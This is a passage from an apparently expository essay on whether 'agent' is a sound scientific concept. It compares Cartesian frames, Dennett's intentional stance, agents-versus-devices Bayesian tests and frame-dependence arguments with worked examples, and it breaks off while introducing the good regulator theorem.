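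Farmers and ant colonies will still exist whatever we call them, so agency is more like jade, which is real but comprises two different minerals, than like phlogiston, which never existed. One reason for a science to stop using such a word in its theories, as with Carnap's fish, is that the things it covers share little beyond the property used to pick them out. Things that are both round and green, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, have nothing else in common.

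The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), applies this test to psychology. Psychologists use the word "concept" for a body of knowledge that is held in long-term memory and used by default when people sort things, reason and make analogies. Someone's concept of a dog might be a list of typical features (a prototype), a set of memories of particular dogs (exemplars), or an understanding of why dogs behave and breed as they do (a theory). Machery thinks that people often have all three, and that the three have little in common. Useful generalisations are about prototypes, or exemplars, or theories, and hardly ever about concepts as such. He therefore wants psychologists to drop the term. *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'* quotes his practical reason, that psychologists would then see that they have to explain what each of the three is and how the mind organises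 the processes that use them.

Machery's critics mostly accept that there are several kinds of concept but reject his conclusion. Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, argues that the evidence supports recognising several kinds, and *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010) remarks that Machery multiplies concepts instead of eliminating them. *How to cut a concept?* (2010) finds a tension between two of his reasons. One is that there are no interesting laws about concepts in general, and the other is that people can use any of the three kinds for the same job, such as sorting. If three different things can do one job, there may be laws about the job that hold for all three.

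The theorem that consistent preferences can be represented by a utility function holds for anything that satisfies its axioms, whatever it is made of. It would therefore cover a farmer, a firm and an ant colony if each satisfied the axioms, even though they work so differently inside that we might doubt they share any laws. Someone who wants to drop "agent" has to reply that the theorem is about consistent choosers. That class excludes many people, who are the clearest agents we know, and the proof never uses the concept of an agent.

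### What the theory of computation is about

Brian Cantwell Smith has made this kind of reply about computation, which Altair used as the model of a well-chosen subject. In his chapter *The Foundations of Computing* (2002), Smith claims that computation isn't a subject matter of its own, and that its mathematical theory is about something else.

The theory of computation grew out of the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes marks on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed list of rules. Suppose the machine starts with two strokes, a gap and three strokes, and ends with five strokes in a row. On the usual account, the strokes represent numbers and the machine has added them. According to the University at Buffalo's *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010), Smith holds instead that theorists use numbers to represent the marks, much as astronomers use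 numbers to represent the positions of planets. On his view, the theory is about how one physical arrangement can change into another, and he describes it as a mathematical theory of the flow of causality.

Sorting gives a small example of what he means. Suppose someone has to put ten numbered cards in order and can only compare two at a time. The cards could start in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$ orders. Since $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 is less than 10!, no method can always succeed with fewer than 22 comparisons. This limit applies to both people and computers, whether or not the numbers represent anything.

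Smith thinks a theory of computation would have to deal with what a computer's symbols mean. We say that a computer calculates a trajectory or monitors somebody's blood pressure, and both descriptions depend on what its symbols are about. He examines seven accounts of computing, among them following an algorithm, processing information and manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning, and finds that none explains that meaning. The symbol-manipulation account fails because computers take part in the world that their symbols describe. For example, a program that records how much memory is free uses some of that memory to store the record.

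So a theory of computation would need a full theory of meaning and of what exists for symbols to refer to, and Smith concludes that there can't be a separate theory of computation. He compares computers with cars. Cars matter enormously to the economy and to people's lives, but engineers explain them by combustion, friction and the strength of steel, and nobody looks for a general theory of them.

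In his blog post *The Coming of "The Age of Significance"?*, Piccinini calls it "wrongheaded" to deny that computability theory is a theory of computation, because it is the deepest knowledge of computation we have. Whether he is right depends largely on how much we ask of a theory. Fresco (2008), in *An analysis of the criteria for evaluating adequate theories of computation*, lists Smith's three demands: a theory must do justice to everything people do with computers, explain all the concepts it relies on, and provide a foundation for the view that minds compute. Kenneth Aizawa commented under Piccinini's post that strange things will happen if you pick a target that broad. Others would divide the concept of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* mentions an argument that no single account can cover both abstract and physical computation.

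Smith and Piccinini agree that the theorems of computability theory are true, so their dispute is partly about a label. But the label can mislead people about what they have understood. Computability theory doesn't explain what makes a pattern of bits a record of somebody's blood pressure. Likewise, we could read the coherence theorems as results about which patterns of choice waste resources. They would be just as useful, but we would no longer expect them to explain what makes something in a brain a belief about the weather. A theory of agents might have to explain that and, like Smith's theory of computation, might first need a theory of nearly everything else.

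### Deriving the agent from a table

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) are the most mathematical attempt to start from something more basic than agents. He begins with a set of possible worlds and considers ways of writing it as a table. Each row is an option for an agent, each column is an option for the agent's environment, and each cell is the world that results from the two.

Suppose that a woman is about to go for a walk:

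| | It rains | The sun shines |
|---|---|---|
| She takes her umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| She leaves it at home | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

In symbols, a frame over a set of worlds $W$ consists of a set $A$ of agent options, a set $E$ of environment options, and a rule that assigns a world $a \cdot e$ to each pair. The agent can ensure a set of worlds $S$ if one of its options leads into $S$ whatever the environment does:

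$$\exists a \in A \;\; \forall e \in E : \; a \cdot e \in S$$

The walker can ensure that she stays dry, because both worlds in the top row are dry. She can't ensure that she carries the umbrella exactly when she needs it, because taking it fails if the sun shines and leaving it fails if it rains.

Now suppose that she can look out of the window first. Her options are then four rules for what to do after looking: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only if it rains, and take it only if the sun shines. The third rule ensures that she carries the umbrella exactly when she needs it. Both tables contain the same four worlds and can describe the same afternoon, but they differ in whether we count her glance through the window as part of her choice.

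We can also swap the rows and columns. The sky is then the agent, with rain and sunshine as its options, and the walker is its environment. Exactly the same mathematics applies to this table as to the others. On this approach, an agent is one side of a division of the possibilities, and there are many such divisions for one world.

One theorem shows how much Garrabrant can get from so little. The agent can control whether the world is in $S$ if it can ensure that the world is in $S$ and can also ensure that it isn't. It can observe whether the world is in $S$ if, for any two options $a$ and $b$, it also has a third option that results in the same world as $a$ whenever the result is in $S$, and in the same world as $b$ whenever it isn't. With the window, the walker can observe the rain in this sense, because she has an option for every combination of responses to the weather. The theorem is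 that no agent can both observe and control the same thing:

1. Suppose that it can do both. Let $a$ be an option that ensures $S$, and $b$ an option that prevents it.
2. Because the agent can observe $S$, it has an option $c$ that matches $b$ if the result is in $S$, and matches $a$ if it isn't.
3. If $c$ results in a world in $S$, it has the same result as $b$. But $b$ never leads into $S$.
4. If $c$ results in a world outside $S$, it has the same result as $a$. But $a$ always leads into $S$.
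5. Both cases are impossible, so the environment can have no options at all, and the table is empty.

If the walker could see, before deciding, whether she was going to carry the umbrella, she could adopt the rule of carrying it exactly when she wasn't going to, which is a contradiction. The standard picture assumes that an agent's inputs are separate from its outputs. Garrabrant derives a version of this separation from the table. Some of the mathematics he needed already existed, because his frames have the same form as Chu spaces, which mathematicians had studied for decades.

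To fill in the bottom row of the table, we need to know what would happen if the walker left her umbrella, even on a day when she takes it. The program in the five-and-ten problem went wrong at this step. A theory of agency ought to explain the answer, but a Cartesian frame takes it as given. The definition also counts too many things as agents. We could write a table in which a pebble's options are to lie on the left or the right of a path, although pebbles don't choose where to lie.

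A reader suggested to Flint that Cartesian frames and his theory of optimisation might complement each other, since his theory has targets but no division between agent and environment, and the frames have the division but no targets. The reader's rough proposal has two conditions. The agent must have an option that reaches the target for a large set of environment options, though not necessarily all, and it must choose that option. If we add a third column for a gale that turns umbrellas inside out, the walker can no longer ensure that she stays dry, but taking the umbrella still keeps her dry in two of the three columns. Flint was interested, and said he strongly sensed a real question here but hadn't managed to put it into words. The proposal would also need an explanation of "choose" in the second condition, and the pebble shows that the first condition isn't enough alone.

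### Taking the agent apart

Garrabrant treats the agent as a whole and asks where it comes from. In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas instead proposed looking at its parts, which may not all be in the same place. They list four things we expect an agent to have: a goal, the capacity to carry out a plan, awareness of its situation, and the ability to plan. For example, a man wants a cup of tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and can work out that he should go downstairs and put it on.

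These four are hard to separate in a person, but other systems often divide them. One of Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's examples is a publicly traded company. The company is a legal entity with the goal of maximising value for its shareholders, but it has no mind with which to pursue that goal. Its board of directors plans, using knowledge partly from employees and headhunters, and the company then takes the formal action, such as appointing a chief executive. In other cases the goal comes from someone else. A doctor treating a patient in a coma observes, plans and acts, but tries to do what the patient would have wanted.

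This approach handles some cases that were awkward for the other theories. We no longer have to decide whether a thermostat is an agent. It senses the temperature and operates the heating, the people in the room supply the goal, and an engineer did the planning years ago. In the giant chess table, whoever filled in the entries did the planning. Dovetail's definition excludes the table, while Kenton and colleagues' test would probably count the table and its maker together as an agent. Once we know who or what supplies each part, it is hard to see what else the two sides disagree about. Such puzzles ought to disappear if the concept of an agent is really several concepts.

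A composer's agency is harder to divide into these parts. Someone writing a symphony may discover what she wants by trying out a theme and disliking it, so planning changes her goal. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that the four parts may form "some intertwined mess", and they aren't sure they have found the right four. They also ask whether some parts are linked so closely that they are difficult to separate. If nobody can build a strong planner without giving it goals of its own, the parts can be separated only in theory.

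We can also divide agency by discipline. In 2025 Jonas Hallgren proposed a phylogeny of agents, a family tree of the ways different sciences model them. His example is the ant colony from the seven test cases. An economist treats a strong scent trail like a high price, a biologist treats the ants like the cells of one organism, and a cognitive scientist treats the trails as a memory. Hallgren suspects that each approach survived because it was good at a particular kind of prediction. A family tree could show which approaches share mathematical ancestors, and so which we can safely combine.

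A commenter objected that ants don't pay each other, and that they behave the same whatever an observer imagines. He wanted a description that didn't depend on an observer. Hallgren replied that economists talk about prices because their mathematics predicts how a crowd coordinates without a leader. That is a fair answer as far as prediction goes, but it leaves open how much agency depends on the observer.

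The approaches ought to disagree about something we can test. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, takes the case of a slime mould, a single cell without a brain that can find the shortest way through a maze to food. He describes a control theorist who models the density $\rho_i$ of the living material in each stretch of tube:

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j}(\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

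The first term moves the density towards a set value $\rho_i^*$ that depends on the available nutrients, and the second spreads material between neighbouring stretches. A cognitive scientist, by contrast, would probably deny that the mould solves anything and would expect it not to learn from experience. Hallgren concludes that different predictions hold in different contexts and that no approach is simply wrong.

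The example is less convincing than it looks. The equation has only one resting state, in which each density is a weighted average of the set values. So it smooths out the map of nutrients, and the mould would find the shortest route only if somebody had already built it into the set values. Models that do find the route usually thicken the tubes that carry more flow, which this one doesn't. The cognitive scientist's prediction also seems wrong. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour reported that slime moulds learn to ignore a bitter substance that turns out to be harmless. Different disciplines may well need different models, but some of the models are mistaken, and a family tree will be more useful if it records which ones failed.

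### Starting from systems or from minds

In a more cautious warning in 2021, Flint wrote that some parts of the world, most obviously human beings, have an unusually large influence on the future. The agent model, which separates an agent from its surroundings, is one way of understanding these parts, but it leaves out how observations arrive, how actions take effect, and what physical machinery does the thinking.

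Flint considers the agent model a good one, but he worries that people use no other, so they can't tell which features belong to the world and which belong to the model. He compares them to people who have treated their refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that they forget there is a difference. The mistake about agents may also be self-fulfilling, because if we believe that people are agents deep down, we will assume that any intelligent machine must be one and build it that way.

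The remedy is to look at the same things through a second model, and Flint ended by asking what that model might be. His own concept of optimising systems, from the year before, is an obvious candidate. But using it this way adds a theory of optimisation to a theory of agents without replacing anything.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, want AI researchers to pay less attention to agents and more to the dynamics of whole systems, models of the world and the computing that physical materials can do. They split the everyday category of agents into three: living things, which produce and maintain themselves; AI systems that give an impression of agency; and tools that give no such impression. They complain that researchers can't agree on a definition of "agent", and that broad definitions may include thermostats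 and even soap bubbles. They also argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical detail to a description of a neural network, which consists of operations on large arrays of numbers.

The lack of an agreed definition of an agent is a weaker objection than it sounds, because biologists have learned a great deal about species while disagreeing about how to define one. The objection that talk of beliefs adds no detail to a network's equations would also count against the concept of pressure. Pressure adds no detail to a complete list of the positions and speeds of the molecules in a tyre, but it lets us predict when the tyre will burst without having such a list. Talk of beliefs could be useful in the same way, depending on how well it helps us predict what the network will do.

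Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also start from whole systems, but they keep the concept of an agent. They say that a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- it can generate actions towards some objective, using information from its environment;
- it can represent how actions are related to outcomes;
- it can adapt when that relationship changes, so that it keeps up or improves its performance.

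This definition builds on the one by Kenton and colleagues, and excludes the thermostat for the same reason. Each condition comes in degrees. A self-driving car can represent what will happen if it brakes, while a person can also imagine what would have happened if she had braked sooner. Miehling and colleagues argue that simple agents, by interacting with one another, people and their surroundings, can form a system with more functional agency than any of them has alone. An ant colony is one example. If they are right, we can't work out what such a system will do by examining its members one at a time. But the theory they ask for would still be about agents, only at more than one level.

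Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also works on the foundations of agency, asks what determines a mind's effects, a question that doesn't mention agents. The standard answer is the mind's utility function combined with its beliefs, but the question leaves room for others. The composer's symphony depended partly on what she wanted when she began, but perhaps more on a folk song she heard in the third year, the limits of the oboe, and a habit of working at night. A list of her preferences might be a poor place to start if we wanted to predict what she would write. The question is also useful for people who think that agents have utility functions, because they have to explain why the utility function, out of everything in the mind, should end up determining what happens. However, the question doesn't determine which concepts we should use to answer it, and any of the other three positions could adopt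 it.

### Replacements need laws too

Most of these writers say that we need new concepts but prove nothing with the ones they suggest, which is a serious weakness by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. Cartesian frames are the main exception, because they have exact definitions and theorems. Hallgren has plenty of equations, but they come from the separate disciplines, and he has no law that connects them. Miehling and colleagues offer a definition and some mechanisms by which agency might emerge. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas offer a classification. Flint gives a warning and Benson-Tilsen poses a question, and both invite others to do the work.

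The history of heat suggests that this complaint carries limited weight without a replacement for the concept of an agent. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two temperatures can be more efficient than an ideal reversible one. He thought of heat as caloric, a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. Physicists later gave up caloric but kept Carnot's result, so a theorem can still hold after the concept behind it is abandoned. The theorems about expected utility might likewise hold without the concept of an agent, so they don't guarantee that it is the right one. But physicists abandoned caloric when they had the conservation of energy to replace it. Until then, a critic who only complained that caloric was a confused idea would have given them little reason to stop using it.

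Economists already have something close to a mathematical theory of divided agency. They study what happens when an owner has the goal and a manager has the information and makes the decisions, and they have proved many results about which contracts will make the manager serve the owner. Free information can never lower the expected utility of someone who decides for herself and uses it properly, but it can hurt an owner if it goes to a manager with different aims. For example, a merchant who learns that a storm is coming may advise a farmer to sell him her wheat cheaply before she hears the forecast. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's approach needs laws of this kind. To prove them, though, economists usually assume that the owner and the manager both maximise expected utility, so each is a complete agent in the standard sense. Their results don't cover a planner that has no goals of its own,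 such as a program that finds the quickest route to wherever its user wants to go.

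## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description of it

One could object that a route-finding program does have the goal of finding quick routes, or that it shares its user's goal while she is using it. Which is right seems to depend on how we describe the program. Similarly, swapping the rows and columns of a Cartesian frame turned the sky into an agent. If a system is an agent only relative to an observer's choices, two researchers could study the same system, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether a theory of agents covers it. Agency would then seem a poor foundation for a theory, but this is a reason to prefer another concept only if that concept doesn't depend on the observer in the same way.

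### A goal for every twitch

Suppose that a robot lies on the floor and twitches its arm once a second for twenty seconds, to the left or to the right, following a fixed list of random digits. It has no sensors and does nothing else. Write $\pi$ for its policy, which gives the next twitch on the list, and define the utility of a complete history $h$ as

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

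The robot is certain to get a utility of 1, and no policy can get more, so it maximises expected utility. The construction uses no fact about twitching, so it works for any other policy. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses this to argue that the coherence theorems alone can't show that a capable system will pursue goals. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, makes the same point about observed behaviour. Whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends this to every object in the universe. A rock, for example, maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

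The argument applies equally to optimisation if we measure it by rankings, because any outcome comes top of some ranking. If we rank the robot's sequence of twitches above the other 1,048,575 possible sequences, it scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The argument is weaker against Flint's definition, because our choice of ranking can't change where a system goes from other starting states. But whether a system meets that definition still depends on which variables we track, as the billiard ball example showed.

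The coherence theorems regain some content if we restrict what the utility function may depend on. The candidate who paid the dean $60 to get his original contract back was wasting money if he cared only about his job and his bank balance. But if his utility function may depend on the whole history, perhaps he just likes swapping contracts. The restriction has to come from outside the theorems, for example from knowledge of what people usually want.

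Another response is that some of these goals are bad explanations. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to find anything that appears blue and shoot it with a laser. An observer might say its goal is to minimise blue, then add exceptions for holograms and faults in its vision when it fires at the wrong things. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve by adding terms to a formula until it passes through every data point but no longer predicts the next one. The reply to Shah similarly suggests asking when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, a question that has better and worse answers even though every object maximises something.

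### Patterns that would be there anyway

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when to describe a system as an agent in *Real Patterns* (1991). We take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If somebody throws a brick at a man, we expect him to duck. We could also take the physical stance and trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his nerves, but nobody could finish the calculation in time.

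Dennett denied that agency is only in the eye of the beholder, and used a grid of 900 black and white dots to explain why. The grid has ten rows of ninety dots, which alternate between ten black and ten white, but some dots are the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and then the exceptions is usually shorter. If nine dots are wrong, the position of each takes about 10 bits, so the whole picture takes about 90 bits plus a short rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing each position would take 2,250 bits, but a more efficient code can get the exceptions down to about 730. If half are wrong, using the rule is no shorter than sending every dot. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

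By this criterion, the twitching robot has no real goal. Its utility function contains the whole list of twenty twitches, so describing its behaviour in terms of the goal is no shorter than listing the twitches.

One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life. In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and eaters on an enormous board and program it to play chess against itself. An observer who knows only the rules of Life can predict every cell with certainty, but to predict one chess move she has to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realises that the computer is playing chess can work out the best move and predict that the program will make it. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. She chooses to describe the system as a chess player, but the regularity that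 makes this description so useful exists on the board whether or not she notices it.

The choice doesn't always have one right answer, though. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what Ella will do and attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. When they disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, sometimes Jones wins and sometimes Brown does, and each treats his own losses as noise. Both make money in the long run. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. But he doesn't think every description is acceptable. He remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers find, although people have by selling them.

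The criterion itself is open to some doubt. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view of simple models as compressed versions of detailed behaviour. The chess example shows one difficulty. A forecast that White will take the rook doesn't specify which cells will be alive, so it can't replace the full list. It is a short description only of the part we care about. Dennett accepts that we often want an inexact copy that keeps what matters to us, but what counts as compression then depends partly on our interests.

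Past success in predicting a system also does not explain why the predictions should keep working. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends Dennett's stance as an account of agency. Shah replied that the stance explains the human concept well, but that people who worry about AI need to know how a system will behave, and why it should still act like an agent, in circumstances unlike any they have observed. jbkjr answered that a model that works in new circumstances will have to mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed. On this view, the stance explains what we mean by "agent", but whether we can rely on its predictions in new circumstances depends on how the system works inside.

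### Odds on an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is something that usually picks the best action for some goal. They average over many possible devices to get the probability $M_d$ of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and over many possible goals to get the probability $M_g$ if it is an agent. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

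$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{device} \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{M_g}{M_d}$$

Suppose a system stands on a grid with possible goals eight steps away to the north, south, east and west. It takes eight steps north and reaches one of them. In our agent model, the four goals are equally likely and an agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.9, so the probability of this walk is about ¼ × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.108. Our device model contains a single device, which moves in a random direction at each step, so the probability of the walk is (¼)⁸, or about 0.000015. The odds are roughly 7,000 to 1 that the system is an agent.

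We can now add a second device, which picks a direction at random and then always goes straight. It produces the walk one time in four. If we give the two devices equal weight, the device model's probability rises to about 0.125, and the probability that the system is an agent falls from over 99.9 per cent to about 46 per cent. Neither the system nor its walk has changed. If we think straight-moving devices are rare and give them a weight of only 1 per cent, the odds are about 43 to 1 in favour of an agent.

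An experiment would help more than an argument about weights. If we build a wall across the path, the straight-moving device bumps into it, while an agent goes round. A sceptic could then add a device that goes round walls, and another for whatever the system does next, but each addition makes the mechanical description longer and more like the overfitted curve.

The published experiments show the same sensitivity. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small maze with four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, it counted as a device, although an onlooker might have said in the second case that it wanted to avoid walls. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and still counted as an agent, because the balloon was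 hard to reach by accident. One that headed for one balloon and then switched to another counted as an agent if the model allowed for changes of goal, but the device description fitted better if it didn't.

The thermostat is a borderline case, on what they call the knife edge, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. They also consider the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Its internals are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to describe it as wanting to win at Go. By the same reasoning, the giant chess table would be an agent, which people who define agents by their structure deny.

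The choice of devices to compare agents against is a problem even in theory. The most general device model includes every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. But some of those programs are planners with a goal written into them. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes a much longer program than writing out a planner does, which limits the odds in favour of agency. If the device model also penalises computing time, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the agent model's planning carries no such penalty. The paper suggests lowering the weight of agents by hand to compensate, and acknowledges that the result is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

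### Four properties, four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the more general claim that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and separate adaptivity from norms to get four properties: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has each property requires an arbitrary choice, and these choices make up the reference frame. Their arguments are stronger for some properties than for others.

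Where we draw a system's boundary can depend on how we describe the system. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may belong to the person holding it or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is best for it. But this doesn't make agency relative in a worrying sense. A hiker with a stick weighs more than a hiker without one, yet weight doesn't depend on the observer, because these are the weights of two different things. Abel and colleagues foresee this objection and rest their case on all four properties, not the boundary alone.

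*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the worry that if an outside agent has to separate a system from its environment, something else has to separate that agent from its own environment, and so on without end. But this regress starts only if no boundary exists until somebody draws it. Far more signals pass between the parts of one brain than between two people in conversation, and this would be true even if nobody measured them.

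The source of action is what distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Here the argument relies on Kenton and colleagues, who say themselves that the results of their test depend on the variables in the causal model. Two plausible sets of variables may therefore give opposite verdicts. Yet some of these disagreements arise because one model leaves out a decision, which makes it worse than a model that includes it. Once we have fixed the variables, the experiment determines the answer, whatever our opinions. So the argument shows that the verdict depends on a choice of variables, but not that the choice is arbitrary.

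The case that agency lies in the description is strongest for goals, because some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. To exclude such goals we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple ones. Abel and colleagues call the choice of this principle arbitrary, which seems too strong, because scientists rely on simplicity whenever they fit a curve. But simplicity can't always pick out one goal, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018. Someone who always does what is best by one utility function behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst by its negative, and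 the two descriptions are about equally long.

Whether a system is adaptive also depends on how we describe it. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a new rule counts. Abel and other colleagues had already proved that we can describe any policy in either way. "Adaptive" may be an incomplete description, like "taller", which is objective once we say taller than whom. But a theory of adaptivity has to complete the description, which involves the same kind of choice as a theory of agents.

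### The room that controls the thermostat

A thermostat and a room form a feedback loop that we can describe in either direction. We usually say that the thermostat controls the room's temperature by switching the heater, but we can also say that the room controls the thermostat. If somebody holds the heater on for too long, the room gets warm, which makes the thermostat keep the heater off for a while. If the heater has been off for too long, the room gets cold, which makes the thermostat switch it on again. Described this way, the room seems to have the goal of keeping the heater on for a certain share of the time, and it adjusts the temperature to achieve this.

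Both descriptions fit what happens when somebody interferes with the heater, but only one fits what happens when the weather changes. Suppose that the heater would keep the room 40 degrees warmer than outside if it ran all the time, and that the warming is proportional to the share of time it runs. To hold the room at 20 degrees when it is 8 degrees outside, the heater must run for 12/40, or 30 per cent, of the time. When it is −4 degrees outside, it must run for 24/40, or 60 per cent. The temperature stays at 20 degrees, while the share of time the heater runs, which is supposedly the room's target, doubles.

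If we say the room has a goal, that goal needs a separate clause for each kind of weather (30 per cent in mild weather, 60 per cent in a frost), whereas "keep the room at 20 degrees" covers all of them. We can also change the thermostat's target by turning a dial, but to change the room's we would have to insulate the walls or open a window. These differences show that two descriptions of one loop need not be equally good, but they don't make the thermostat much of an agent. Both the thermostat and the room fail the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, because neither would change its rule if the heater began to cool the room.

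### Frames, speeds and insides

Velocity also depends on a frame, and physicists have an excellent theory of it. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and at 105 relative to the ground. Observers on the train and on the ground can convert one number into the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed. They also agree on many facts, such as whether the train will hit the one in front.

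Frame-dependence therefore doesn't rule out a theory of agency. But physicists have rules for converting between frames, and quantities that are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet found much of either for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they lack an exact definition of a frame, a formal proof of their claim and a rule for choosing among frames.

There is at least a partial substitute for a conversion rule. If two observers measure simplicity by the length of a program, each in a different programming language, their measurements differ by at most the length of a translator between the languages. When one description is vastly shorter than another, it will therefore be the shorter one in all ordinary languages. "It plays to win" is shorter than a list of the chess table's entries in any of them. The two descriptions of a thermostat are so close in length that their order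 may depend on the language. There may therefore be no answer for the thermostat, even if there is one for the table.

Researchers can also hold the frame fixed. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look for its effects. Its claims compare cases in which those choices match, much as we rank two runners by timing them over the same distance. The paper denies that this dependence on choices makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer.

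Defining agents by their structure seems to avoid the problem, because a system either contains a search procedure or doesn't. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to judge agency, because circumstances may prevent a system from doing what it could, and systems that behave alike can have very different mechanisms. The greenhouse program and the chess table illustrate these points.

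But someone still has to identify the parts. A stream of gliders in Dennett's chess computer stands for a move only under a scheme that matches streams to symbols. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures, would have needed such a scheme to read them. How freely we may read beliefs into a regulator is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, since we can test a scheme's predictions. If a group of cells really represents the aim of the game, changing those cells in the right way should make the computer play to lose. A scheme invented afterwards to fit the twitching robot would fail such a test.

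### The price of keeping each position

All four positions depend on the observer to some degree, so this dependence alone gives us no reason to abandon agents for something broader. A theory of agents can still work if it specifies its variables and the rival explanations, and ranks descriptions by simplicity or by experiment. "Agent" then becomes a comparative term, and in some cases, probably including the thermostat, there is no answer to whether a system is one. Requiring internal structure reduces this problem, but that structure then has to be found in systems that nobody has labelled.

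An advantage of a theory of optimisation is that it can treat the thermostat and the room as a single system, as Flint's definition does, so we don't have to decide which controls the other. But whether that system counts as optimising depends on which variables we track, and if we ask which part does the optimising, we again have to decide where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment.

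Adaptivity depends least on an observer's description when a system's own survival determines which changes matter, since a cell dies at the same temperature however we describe it. But this leaves out the composer and the chess program, and if we extend the theory to cover them, we again have to say what each is trying to do. People who want new basic concepts can treat agency's dependence on description as part of the subject, as Cartesian frames do, so it is less of a problem for them than for the others. They still need a reason to prefer the frame in which the walker chooses and the sky doesn't.

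## Whether strong optimisers and adaptive systems must have agents inside

The choice between the four positions would matter less if every system that optimises or adapts well enough had to contain the parts of an agent: a model of the world, a representation of what it values, and something that plans. Someone who started from optimisation would then have to study these parts to explain the strongest cases, and would prove much the same theorems as someone who started from agents. If some strong optimisers lack these parts, a theory of optimisation and a theory of agents are about different things.

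Natural selection seems to be a counterexample to the claim that strong optimisers must have agents inside, because it produced eyes and wings without a model of the world or a plan. But it needed an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years. It is more plausible that a single system must have an agent inside if it has to succeed without so many failures, or in many different surroundings. People have been trying to prove versions of this narrower claim since 1970.

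### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology". They argued that if a brain successfully and efficiently regulates its owner's survival, it must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, a regulator acts, and the state and the action together produce an outcome. They call regulation successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

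$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

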